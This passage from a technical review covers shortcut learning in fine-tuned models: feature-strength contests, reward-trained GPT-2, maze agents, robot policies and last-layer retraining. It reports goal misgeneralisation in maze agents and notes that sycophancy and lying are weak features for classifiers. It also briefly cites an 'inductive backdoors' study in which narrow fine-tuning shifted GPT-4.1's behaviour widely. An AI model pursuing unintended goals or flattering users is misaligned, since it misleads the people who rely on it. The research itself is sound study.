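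Measuring activations just before the answer reduced the discrepancy. The rank correlation between a feature's effect on the activations and its fine-tuning strength was 0.85 there, compared with 0.63 for the passage average. By that position, the model may already have collected the relevant information from a single planted word. Teams forecasting the outcome of fine-tuning should therefore be cautious about using the passage average.

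A feature's strength also depended on which layer the probe was trained on. Language was strong in the first and last layers but much weaker in the middle ones, while an argumentative structure showed the opposite pattern. A company that trained a probe on its confounded passages could therefore get a different classifier by choosing another layer.

### Which features are strong

Leetspeak and language, which both affect almost every word of a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

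The low rank of lying and sycophancy is a problem for developers who train classifiers to detect them. Suppose that every sycophantic reply in a training set answers a user who wants reassurance. If the user's wish for reassurance is the stronger feature, the classifier may learn to detect that and miss sycophancy towards other users. Accidental pairings like this occur in practice. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that datasets for training language models after pretraining contain incidental patterns that developers often do not notice, and that models learn them.

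A feature may have a low strength because the model cannot detect it. A model with 1.7 billion weights, for example, may be unable to recognise that a claim is false, and therefore unable to use lying as a feature. The study repeated these contests with Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights. All the safety-related features were stronger in this model after fine-tuning, most clearly harmfulness, but they mostly remained weak. The larger model could also learn to use lying when the prompt named that feature, so an inability to recognise false claims does not fully explain why it favoured other features by default.

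### Other models and kinds of training

The ranking was similar in other models. The study compared Qwen3-1.7B with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and two larger Qwen models on 100 pairs. The rank correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and lower for fine-tuning, from 0.82 for Qwen3-32B to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B. The study's account is inconsistent about whether this comparison covered all 37 features or only the earlier 21. The agreement still suggests that much of the ranking comes from something the models share, perhaps their training text or the features themselves.

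Realistic chat formatting made little difference either: the same feature won in 91 of 100 pairs. When the model was given labelled examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, the ranking of features still correlated with the ranking from fine-tuning, at about 0.63. But the margins were roughly six times smaller, and a model of this size could barely do the task from prompt examples alone.

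The study also tested whether the ranking applies when a model generates text. It trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for instance by responding cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. On the conflict cells, the behaviour could follow either feature. For every pair with clearly different strengths, most responses followed the feature that the classifier had used. The average agreement was +0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1, meaning that about 90% of responses fitted that feature. For safety-related behaviours, the figures were +0.83 for refusing, +0.60 for being cautious and +0.56 for disclosing information.

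Training on preferences gave similar results. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better, gave a score of +0.80, compared with +0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task. A reward model, which is trained on such preferences to score responses, also learned the stronger feature when a style always accompanied the better response.

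*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between training methods when it compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO and another preference-based method. The preference-based methods could be more robust in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context. The paper used partial correlations of 10% or 90% and measured performance on each task. The feature-strength study measured only which feature the model followed when the two were perfectly correlated and clearly different in strength. Training methods could lead models to follow the same feature in that setting and still differ in how well they use the examples that break the correlation in a partly confounded dataset.

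### Where a single strength fails

For most pairs, reversing the pairing did not change which feature the model relied on. There were clear exceptions, which would not occur if each feature had one fixed strength. The model relied on mood when it was fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but on confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. Reversal also changed the result when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in brackets.

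These reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning, and usually when the two features had related effects on the activations. For instance, confidence and happiness might shift the activations in similar directions. However, some pairs with related effects did not reverse, and the experiments did not reveal a reliable way to predict which pairs would. In the class-mean calculation, the product of the two shifts cancels out even if they point in similar directions, so related shifts alone do not explain the reversals.

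Results were also unreliable when the two features were about equally strong. Roughly 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that confidently gave nearly every passage the same label. In other cases, the dominant feature changed when training was repeated. A run that collapsed in this way onto a single label has a log-odds difference near zero, so the strengths alone cannot distinguish it from a real balance between the two features.

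The other exception appeared when the study extended the task to six correlated features. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less well, to an extent that depended on the probe's layer, and the study concluded that the ranking from pairs does not carry over simply to larger sets. This limits the ranking's use on ordinary datasets. The company's Spanish code may also come from one decade, use one programming language and follow one team's formatting habits, and measuring the strengths of features in pairs may not show which of these a classifier will use.

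### Attempts to steer the classifier

A team that knows its intended concept is the weaker feature can try several remedies, the simplest of which is to say in the prompt what the labels mean. The study put a description of one feature in the prompt and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form. In the large majority of cases, the description made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature, including in most of the cases where the model had favoured the other feature under the neutral prompt. When the prompt asked the company's model to distinguish code from prose, the fine-tuned classifier sorted passages by whether they were code, even though its training passages were still all Spanish code and English prose.

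Naming a feature in the prompt barely changed the averaged activations or the probes' results on them, even though the instruction came before the passage and so could have changed how the model represented the text. The prompt seems to change how the model arrives at its answer, which a probe that reads only the passage misses. Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, even did worse when the prompt named them, though the author points out that they had little room to improve.

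Making the weaker feature more obvious in the text had a smaller effect. For lying, this meant making every sentence of a passage an outrageous falsehood. On average, this change moved fine-tuned classifiers about 3.7 nats towards the weaker feature and probes only 0.22. It changed which feature won in 58% of close fine-tuning contests, but not in the decisive ones. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the classifier labelled an unemotional passage by its tone with a margin of 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false.

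Counterexamples provide direct evidence against the stronger feature. Earlier experiments could not show whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the training set matters, because the two rose together. Warstadt and colleagues kept the dataset at 10,000 sentences, and Lovering and colleagues also raised both at once. The feature-strength study found that the number matters, for both probes and fine-tuning. This may be because a classifier soon fits the matched examples, which then produce very small gradients, so adding more of them does little to dilute the counterexamples. If the result holds, the company could double its Spanish code and English prose without needing twice as many passages of English code and Spanish prose.

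The study also included missing-cell tests, which added a whole third cell with labels that followed the weaker feature. Across the 663 pairs, adding this cell moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. In 69% of cases, this was enough for the classifier to label the fourth cell correctly.

It failed systematically when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats (odds of roughly 330,000 to 1). Simple arithmetic shows why there should be a limit. If the third cell shifts a classifier 12 nats towards the intended feature, a feature that started 8 nats behind ends up 4 ahead, but one that started 16 behind is still 4 behind. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours, because these were the weakest features and so had the largest gaps.

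These failures need not mean that the classifiers still relied on the shortcut alone, since a rule that requires both features also fits the three training cells. The strength of the shortcut also seems to matter, though the average shift hides this. When the shortcut changed the whole text, as leetspeak does, the third cell barely shifted the classifier.

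## Generated behaviour, game agents and robots

For a model that writes text or controls a robot, a conflict test examines what the model does instead of which label it gives. In the feature-strength study, a model's written replies usually followed the same feature as a classifier's labels, but that model was trained on example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, a scoring function returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely without showing the model a correct answer.

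### Rewarding GPT-2 for positive and negative reviews

A workshop paper from 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tests whether the findings of Lovering and colleagues also apply to this kind of training. The main experiments used GPT-2, an early and small language model, which had to continue film reviews. Each review began with a short prefix that contained the intended feature, the shortcut, both or neither. Another model, already trained to recognise sentiment, gave the finished text a score M for how positive it was. The reward was

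reward = M if the prompt has the intended feature, and −M if it does not

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-2 therefore had to write positive text when the feature was present and negative text when it was absent.

In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the shortcut was an opening "A". The matched cells used for training had the prefixes "A film review:" and "Movie review:", and the conflict cells had "Film review:" and "A movie review:". Across the tasks, the reward in the conflict cells rose with relative extractability, the ratio of the two features' description lengths. The researchers report that the correlation is statistically significant. They found the same pattern in a larger GPT-2 and in toxicity tasks, but they had only six sentiment tasks and four toxicity tasks.

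They then added counterexamples that had the shortcut without the intended feature, and looked for the share at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on new prompts of that kind:

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | opening hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
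| "film" instead of "movie" | opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

Lovering and colleagues' account predicts this order, but the 50% in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. With that share of counterexamples, three quarters of the training prompts called for negative text. A model that wrote negative text after every prompt would earn a full reward on the counterexamples without learning anything about spaces. The researchers suspect this happened, because the reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features and called for positive text.

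Results were also mixed for the remaining combination, where prompts had the intended feature without the shortcut. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, but GPT-2 still did not learn the intended rule for most of the hard features. It may have learned a separate response for each of the three combinations it was trained on, which would leave it with no rule for the fourth.

In a simpler experiment, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was trained to respond to a prompt of ten digits with five more. The reward was highest for a rising sequence if the prompt had the intended feature and for a falling one if it did not. The features came from the number lists of Lovering and colleagues, so the shortcut was again whether the prompt contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether the prompt contained a 1, which is about as extractable as the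 shortcut, the network earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward with 10% counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last digits matched, which has a relative extractability of 0.29, 10% counterexamples were not enough to reach that level.

The researchers left out GPT-2 runs that earned a low reward on prompts with neither feature, because a developer would normally discard such models. So the results cover only runs that at least partly succeeded.

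### A yellow line in a maze

Reinforcement learning can also train a game-playing agent from random weights. Di Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze usually went to the gem when placed in a new maze with a red line and a yellow gem. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended.

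Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a flaw in that comparison. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a smaller maze with pure colours to remove this difference. The new maze also cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

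The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it. They also counted each agent's steps, to separate preference from skill. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

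Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Changing the seed alone could therefore produce an agent that followed shape instead of colour.

The paper's explanation starts from how a computer stores an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on red will barely detect a green line and will go to the yellow gem, while one that relies on green can detect both objects.

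Shape still matters in this account. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, and the yellow gem is as bright as the line. An agent that uses only this grid and prefers the line must therefore be responding to its shape.

To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a black background. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents that had a preference were split roughly evenly. An agent that relies on green cannot see a red line on black, so it should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. These two preferences tended to occur together, but one explained only 56% of the variation in the other. The researchers also expected agents trained on a red line on black to generalise as intended, because that line is visible in only one grid. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, however, these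 agents also split about evenly, which has not yet been explained.

In the largest batch, 512 agents learned to reach a white line. Only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. An experiment with five or ten seeds would almost certainly not have produced such an agent.

All of these agents started from random weights, so they illustrate underspecification but provide no evidence about fine-tuning. A pretrained network might favour colour or shape before it is trained on the maze, and its preference might then vary less between seeds.

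### Robots that infer the task from the scene

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces robot movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want. These demonstrations often cover only a few tasks in each scene, so the model may be able to work out the task from the images without using the instruction.

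Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured this by removing the instruction. They used LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, and models already fine-tuned on it. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 |

One group of LIBERO tasks uses the same scene for every task, so the image does not identify the task. Without the instruction, no model succeeded in more than 10.2% of trials in this group, which supports the view that the models had inferred the other LIBERO tasks from the scene.

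The researchers then gave the models new instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the object from the training task in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. When Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from one set of scenes, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot on new combinations of familiar skills. The robot had to pick up one of four coloured cubes and place it on one of four coloured plates, which makes 16 combinations. The demonstrations covered only the four in which cube and plate had the same colour. Each skill, such as picking up the blue cube or placing a cube on the green plate, therefore appeared in training, but 12 of the combinations did not. A harder version added a third step,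 pressing a coloured button, and used two colours for each step. Its demonstrations covered two of the eight combinations.

This training set is confounded because the cube and the plate are always the same colour. Once the gripper holds the blue cube, a model can predict the blue plate from the picture alone, so it can fit every demonstration without using the part of the instruction about the plate.

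After ordinary fine-tuning, the models almost always succeeded on the demonstrated combinations but almost always failed on the new ones. The last column gives the results for CRAFT, a training method that Yang and colleagues propose. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task and model | Demonstrated combinations, ordinary fine-tuning | New combinations, ordinary fine-tuning | New combinations, CRAFT |
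|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and plate, π0.5 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 84.2 |
| Cube and plate, π0 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 64.3 |
| Cube and plate, GR00T N1.7 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 72.1 |
| Cube, plate and button, π0.5 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| Cube, plate and button, π0 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| Cube, plate and button, GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

Lighter fine-tuning helped one of three models. When Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, its success on new cube-and-plate combinations rose from 8.4% to 46.3%. The same change left the other two below 3%.

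CRAFT trains on pairs that keep the picture from a demonstration but change the instruction to a new combination. No demonstration contains the correct movements for such a pair. For example, the picture might show the robot holding the blue cube, while the new instruction names the green plate. Some demonstrations show a cube being placed on the green plate, but the cube and the arm are in other positions, so the robot cannot copy those movements.

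CRAFT solves this by splitting the information that controls movement into two parts. The skill part represents the skill the robot needs at that moment and uses both the picture and the instruction. The state part represents the state of the scene and uses only the picture. CRAFT combines the skill part from the altered pair with the state part from a real demonstration of the green plate, and trains the combination to reproduce the movements in that demonstration. The skill part can help only if it represents "place on the green plate", even though the picture it came from shows a blue cube.

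Some altered instructions change what the robot should do immediately, and others change only a later step. With π0.5, training on the immediate changes alone gave 14.7% success on new cube-and-plate combinations, and training on the later changes alone gave 0.4%. Training on both gave 84.2%. On a real robot with four cubes and four plates, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on new combinations, compared with 9 of 60 after ordinary fine-tuning. Each method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the demonstrated combinations.

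The failures suggest that the models used part of the instruction. Yang and colleagues also gave publicly available models new combinations of object and target in a LIBERO scene. When π0.5 was told to put the wine bottle on the stove, in one trial it put the bottle on the rack, as in a demonstrated task. Across five new combinations, π0.5 followed the instruction in 50.9% of trials, and in another 38.4% it completed a demonstrated task with the object named in the instruction. π0 instead completed a demonstrated task with the target named in the instruction in 48.8% of its trials. Depending on the model, between 8% and 38% of trials ended with none of these tasks completed, sometimes because the robot had failed to grasp the object. The researchers accept that the shortcut may not be the only cause of the failures.

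Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that some models use the instruction as a shortcut, going to where the named object was during training instead of finding it in the picture. They compared six models in scenes where the requested object was not in its usual training position. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location from the scene's original task whatever the instruction. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0, mostly went to the requested object's training position.

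Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of π0.5's attention and showed that it had kept its ability to find the requested object. When another object had taken the requested object's place, π0.5 reached the requested one in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route from the instruction through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movements raised it to 64. The network was therefore using the image, but it usually moved to the location it had learned in training. With every object in its training position, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

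### Language agents and the rules they miss

Even explicit written rules may not prevent a shortcut. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to manage purchases in a simulated company. Each of the model's planned actions depends on conditions such as a supplier's certificate or a manager's permission. When a condition fails, the model should withdraw the actions that have lost their support and continue with the rest. Some actions have more than one source of support and should go ahead as long as one remains.

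None of the 3,000 scenarios in the original training set included alternative support, so an action that lost one of its conditions always lost its support. The data therefore fitted both the intended rule and the simpler rule of withdrawing any action that mentions a failed condition. In the test, the model wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support. Three versions of the model fine-tuned on a richer set that included alternative support each made this mistake at most once.

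Every prompt in Abouzahra's study included the correct rule, with a worked example. In the feature-strength study, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the classifier towards it, so the two studies' results differ on how far instructions can make up for missing examples. This may be partly because Abouzahra's rule was one of many in a long prompt.

The problem barely showed in the overall scores. The fine-tuned models agreed with the correct policy on 77% to 92% of decisions, compared with 45% to 54% for the same model before fine-tuning. But they became worse at following a rule that neither training set covered. When two actions were not allowed together, the model was supposed to carry out a reduced version of the later one. The original model did this in 20 of 40 cases, and the four fine-tuned versions did it in 0 to 9. Abouzahra ran the original model at lower numerical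 precision than the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

The richer training set also led models to withdraw more actions that they should have kept. In one test, the models trained on it correctly withdrew 26 to 41 of the 55 actions whose authority had lapsed, compared with 13 for the model trained on the original set. But they kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 actions that had independent authority, compared with 12 for the model trained on the original set. They may have become more likely to withdraw actions in general without learning to distinguish the two kinds of authority.

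Abouzahra warns that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an internal representation or a learning mechanism. The 26 errors fit the simpler rule about failed conditions, but other rules could also produce them. A model that stops applying a rule may also still retain it. The cause in the training data is uncertain too, because the richer set differed from the original in several ways and each version of the model comes from a single training run.

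These errors all occurred within the purchasing task, but narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far more widely than its training data would suggest. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 208 examples in which it called bird species by names that went out of use after the 19th century. When asked about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in that century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. A rule that applied only to birds would have fitted the examples equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broader behaviour was easier to learn because the pretraining text contains many 19th-century writers and nobody who is old-fashioned only about birds. They offer this explanation after the fact and have no general theory that predicts how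 far a dataset's effects will spread. A conflict test would not have helped much here, because it compares two features that the researcher has already thought of.

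## Measurements inside the network

A fine-tuned classifier that labels English code as "prose" may have lost the distinction between code and prose, or it may only have stopped using it. Both faults produce the same errors, so the classifier's answers alone are not enough to tell which has occurred. The difference matters to the company because retraining a small part of the network on some balanced passages may be enough if the distinction is still present in the activations, whereas a network that has lost it has to learn it again. Researchers have investigated this by reading features out of the activations, retraining only the last layer, deleting neurons and measuring how quickly an old ability returns. In most of the pretrained networks they studied, much of the intended concept was still present.

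### What a probe can and cannot show

To probe one layer of its classifier for the code feature, the company would need to train the probe on passages from all four cells. A probe trained only on Spanish code and English prose could learn to detect Spanish, just as the fine-tuned classifier did.

If the probe is right on 95% of new passages, a linear rule can recover the difference between code and prose from that layer. But the network may not have learned the difference in training, and its later layers may not use it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed untrained image networks with random weights. They could read an object's colour without error from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Random layers scramble an image but keep much of the information in it. A probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as the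 accuracy of the same kind of probe before fine-tuning.

A low score from a linear probe is ambiguous too. The network may encode the feature nonlinearly, or the researcher may have probed the wrong layer or the wrong position in the text, as with the planted strings in the feature-strength study. A more flexible probe can find nonlinear encodings, but it may also compute the feature from raw information that the network only passed along.

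Comparing whole sets of activations can mislead as well. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy feature and a hard one. Its activations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone, even though it also represented the hard one.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by removing the feature from the activations, as *Amnesic Probing* proposes, or by retraining or deleting parts of the network.

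### Shape, colour and texture

Hermann and Lampinen studied how training affects features that a network does not need. They created 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, a deeper image network, to recognise one of these features, and trained linear probes to read out all three. The training images included seven values of each feature, so guessing would give an accuracy of 14.3%.

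When the features varied independently, training made the target feature easier to read than in the untrained network, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other two features became harder to read, but accuracy stayed above chance.

In another experiment, as in the company's dataset, two features always occurred together and both predicted the label perfectly. When shape and colour were paired, the probe could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to read. The order of preference (colour, then shape, then texture) matched how easily a probe could read the features from an untrained network, so readability before training may be one sign of a feature's availability.

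Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on lists of 32 binary values. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a linear rule could detect, and the other half contained a hard feature that required XOR. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature predicted it 90% of the time. A linear probe could reliably read the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using that feature, and nonlinear probes did little better.

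In that case, a network that followed the shortcut did not represent the intended concept. But these networks started from random weights, whereas a pretrained network may already have learned the intended concept. Hermann and Lampinen point out that pretraining could also suppress features that a later task needs.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reported more encouraging results in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on three versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

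| Training images with a matching background | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The third network was fine-tuned without any conflict examples, and it misclassified most of the images in its worst group. When the background was removed, however, it classified birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. This is stronger evidence than a probe result, because the network's own output depended on the bird.

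Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The class-mean calculation assumes that features add up in a similar way.

If the earlier layers still supply the right information, a new last layer should be able to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting. They kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last one with a linear classifier trained on a small set of new examples in which every group was equally common. The new layer is effectively a probe that produces the network's output. Because the earlier layers don't change, any improvement must come from information they already provided.

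Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the method to four image datasets and two text datasets. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned network from 68.8% to 91.1%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, none of the 78 networks tested exceeded 51% before retraining, and the best reached 92.2% afterwards.

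The researchers made the same comparison for group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst group. It reached 90.6% on Waterbirds without a new last layer and 90% with one. Group DRO therefore produced features no better than those of ordinary fine-tuning, and its advantage came from how the last layer weighted them. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, including the two on which they fine-tuned BERT.

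But Waterbirds is an unusually favourable case, because ImageNet contains many photographs of birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2%. The same kind of network, also with a new last layer, reached 92.9% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Most of what the new layer used was therefore present before fine-tuning, so the result is good evidence that biased fine-tuning preserved the concept, but not that the network learned the concept from it.

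On the other image datasets, fine-tuning made a new last layer perform better for every network. On CelebA, it also made gender harder to decode from many of the networks, even though gender was the shortcut. A network can come to rely on a shortcut without representing it more clearly.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, later tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could help the worst group, but that the retrained networks were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

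Retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the new examples were no better balanced than the original training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this was because of neural collapse, in which the activations of all training examples in a class shrink towards their mean, which the largest group dominates. The activations of new examples would not have collapsed, so a new last layer could learn a better boundary from them. But Hill and colleagues found little sign of collapse within a normal length of training.

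Retraining the last layer gave no improvement when the groups had the same proportions in the new examples as in the training set, but it helped greatly when the groups were better balanced. Some methods that had appeared to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. Retraining the last layer of the company's network on new Spanish code and English prose would therefore achieve little unless the new examples also included English code and Spanish prose.

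### How full fine-tuning can distort features

Last-layer retraining works only if fine-tuning leaves good features in the earlier layers. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how fine-tuning can damage those features. Their theory covers a two-layer linear network with one pretrained layer and one new layer.

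Suppose that each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already found the useful feature, x₁ + x₂, so the new last layer only has to multiply it by 2. The network's output is

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights, both equal to 1, and v is the new weight, which starts at 0. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is 0.

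If training changes only the last layer, v rises to 2. The output is then 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct for every input, including those with values of x₂ that never occurred in fine-tuning.

If training changes all the weights, b₁ and v grow together. The weight b₂ stays at 1, because it multiplies x₂, which is always 0, and so has no effect on the loss. To fit the examples, the network needs v × b₁ = 2. With very small training steps, v² and b₁² grow by the same amount, so v² = b₁² − 1 throughout. Together these two conditions give b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, and the output is

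f(x) = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂

The fine-tuned network is still perfect on the fine-tuning data, where x₂ is always zero, but it is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Kumar and colleagues call this effect feature distortion. Training changes the features only in the directions in which the training inputs vary, so a last layer that suits the changed features no longer suits the unchanged ones.

They prove that, under certain conditions, an error of this kind is present throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove it. This happens because the last layer starts out wrong, and the earlier layer changes while the last layer is still being corrected. In the example, training the last layer first would bring v to 2. The error would then be zero, and later training of the whole network would change nothing.

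Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten changes of data, such as training on sketches of objects and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings. The average accuracies were:

| Layers trained | Familiar kind of data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed datasets. The two exceptions were test sets designed to closely resemble the originals.

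On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the activations for images of the familiar kind by an average distance of 0.0188, compared with 0.0167 for images of other breeds and species. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but its size is only about 13%, so the real networks changed almost as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

These experiments concern unfamiliar inputs, and the theory does not fully apply to shortcuts. The proof that training only the last layer does better requires the fine-tuning inputs to vary along every direction in which the pretrained features vary. The company's dataset does not meet this requirement, because language never varies separately from kind of text. Training only the last layer would protect the code feature from distortion, but the new layer could still sort the conflict cells by language. Distortion may explain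 why an intended concept deteriorates, but a classifier can follow a shortcut without it.

### A network that counts letters

It is hard to know exactly what a large language model could do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by using small transformers and artificial tasks. In their main experiment, a transformer learns to count one letter in a string and is then fine-tuned to count another.

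An artificial grammar generates the strings, and special symbols at the start indicate the task, such as counting the letter a. The fine-tuning task is to count the letter b. In the fully confounded version, every string has one more b than a, so the network can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding 1. This shortcut and the intended rule both give 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but if the string has four a's and only one b, the shortcut still gives 5 while the intended rule gives 1.

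Jain and colleagues varied how much the network had learned about b before fine-tuning. In one version of pretraining, the network had to count a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in 0.1%. In another, it had to count a in half of the examples, b in 30% and the letter c in 20%. They also varied the share of fine-tuning strings that fitted the shortcut.

Networks that had rarely counted b in pretraining did well only on test strings that kept the fixed difference. Those that had counted b more often learned to count it correctly on all kinds of strings, even when most of the fine-tuning strings fitted the shortcut, as long as some did not. Warstadt and colleagues similarly found that more pretraining helped RoBERTa learn from a few counterexamples.

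Jain and colleagues argue that the networks that failed had kept their old ability to count *a* and added a "wrapper", the researchers' term for a small transformation applied to the result of an existing ability. In this case, the wrapper adds 1 to the count.

Pruning, which means deleting parts of a network, was used first to test whether fine-tuning had dismantled the old procedure for counting a. The pruning targeted neurons whose removal would make the fine-tuned network better at counting a. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell accordingly. Removing so few neurons could hardly have restored the ability if fine-tuning had dismantled the old procedure.

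The researchers also trained linear probes on the output of each layer, using strings without the fixed difference. In most cases, the probes could recover the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. They became less accurate when the network had little experience of b and was fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates. The higher rate was a tenth of the average rate in pretraining, and the lower rate was a hundredth.

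Finally, the researchers trained the fine-tuned networks to count a again. Networks with more experience of b relearned this within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little experience of b, which had relied on the shortcut, took about 3,000. A comparison network that had started out counting b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and succeeded only with the higher learning rate. The shortcut networks' old ability to count a therefore gave them a fairly modest head start.

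Jain and colleagues repeated the counting experiment with transformers whose weights they had compiled from a written program, so they knew exactly how the networks counted a's. After fine-tuning, these networks still attended to the a's in the string. This changed only when the researchers used the higher learning rate and data without the fixed difference.

The ability that survived in these experiments is the one the shortcut uses. Many of the networks had barely learned the intended concept, which was counting b. The results show that a network can build a shortcut from an old ability while leaving that ability almost intact, but they are only indirect evidence about an intended concept that the network has stopped using.

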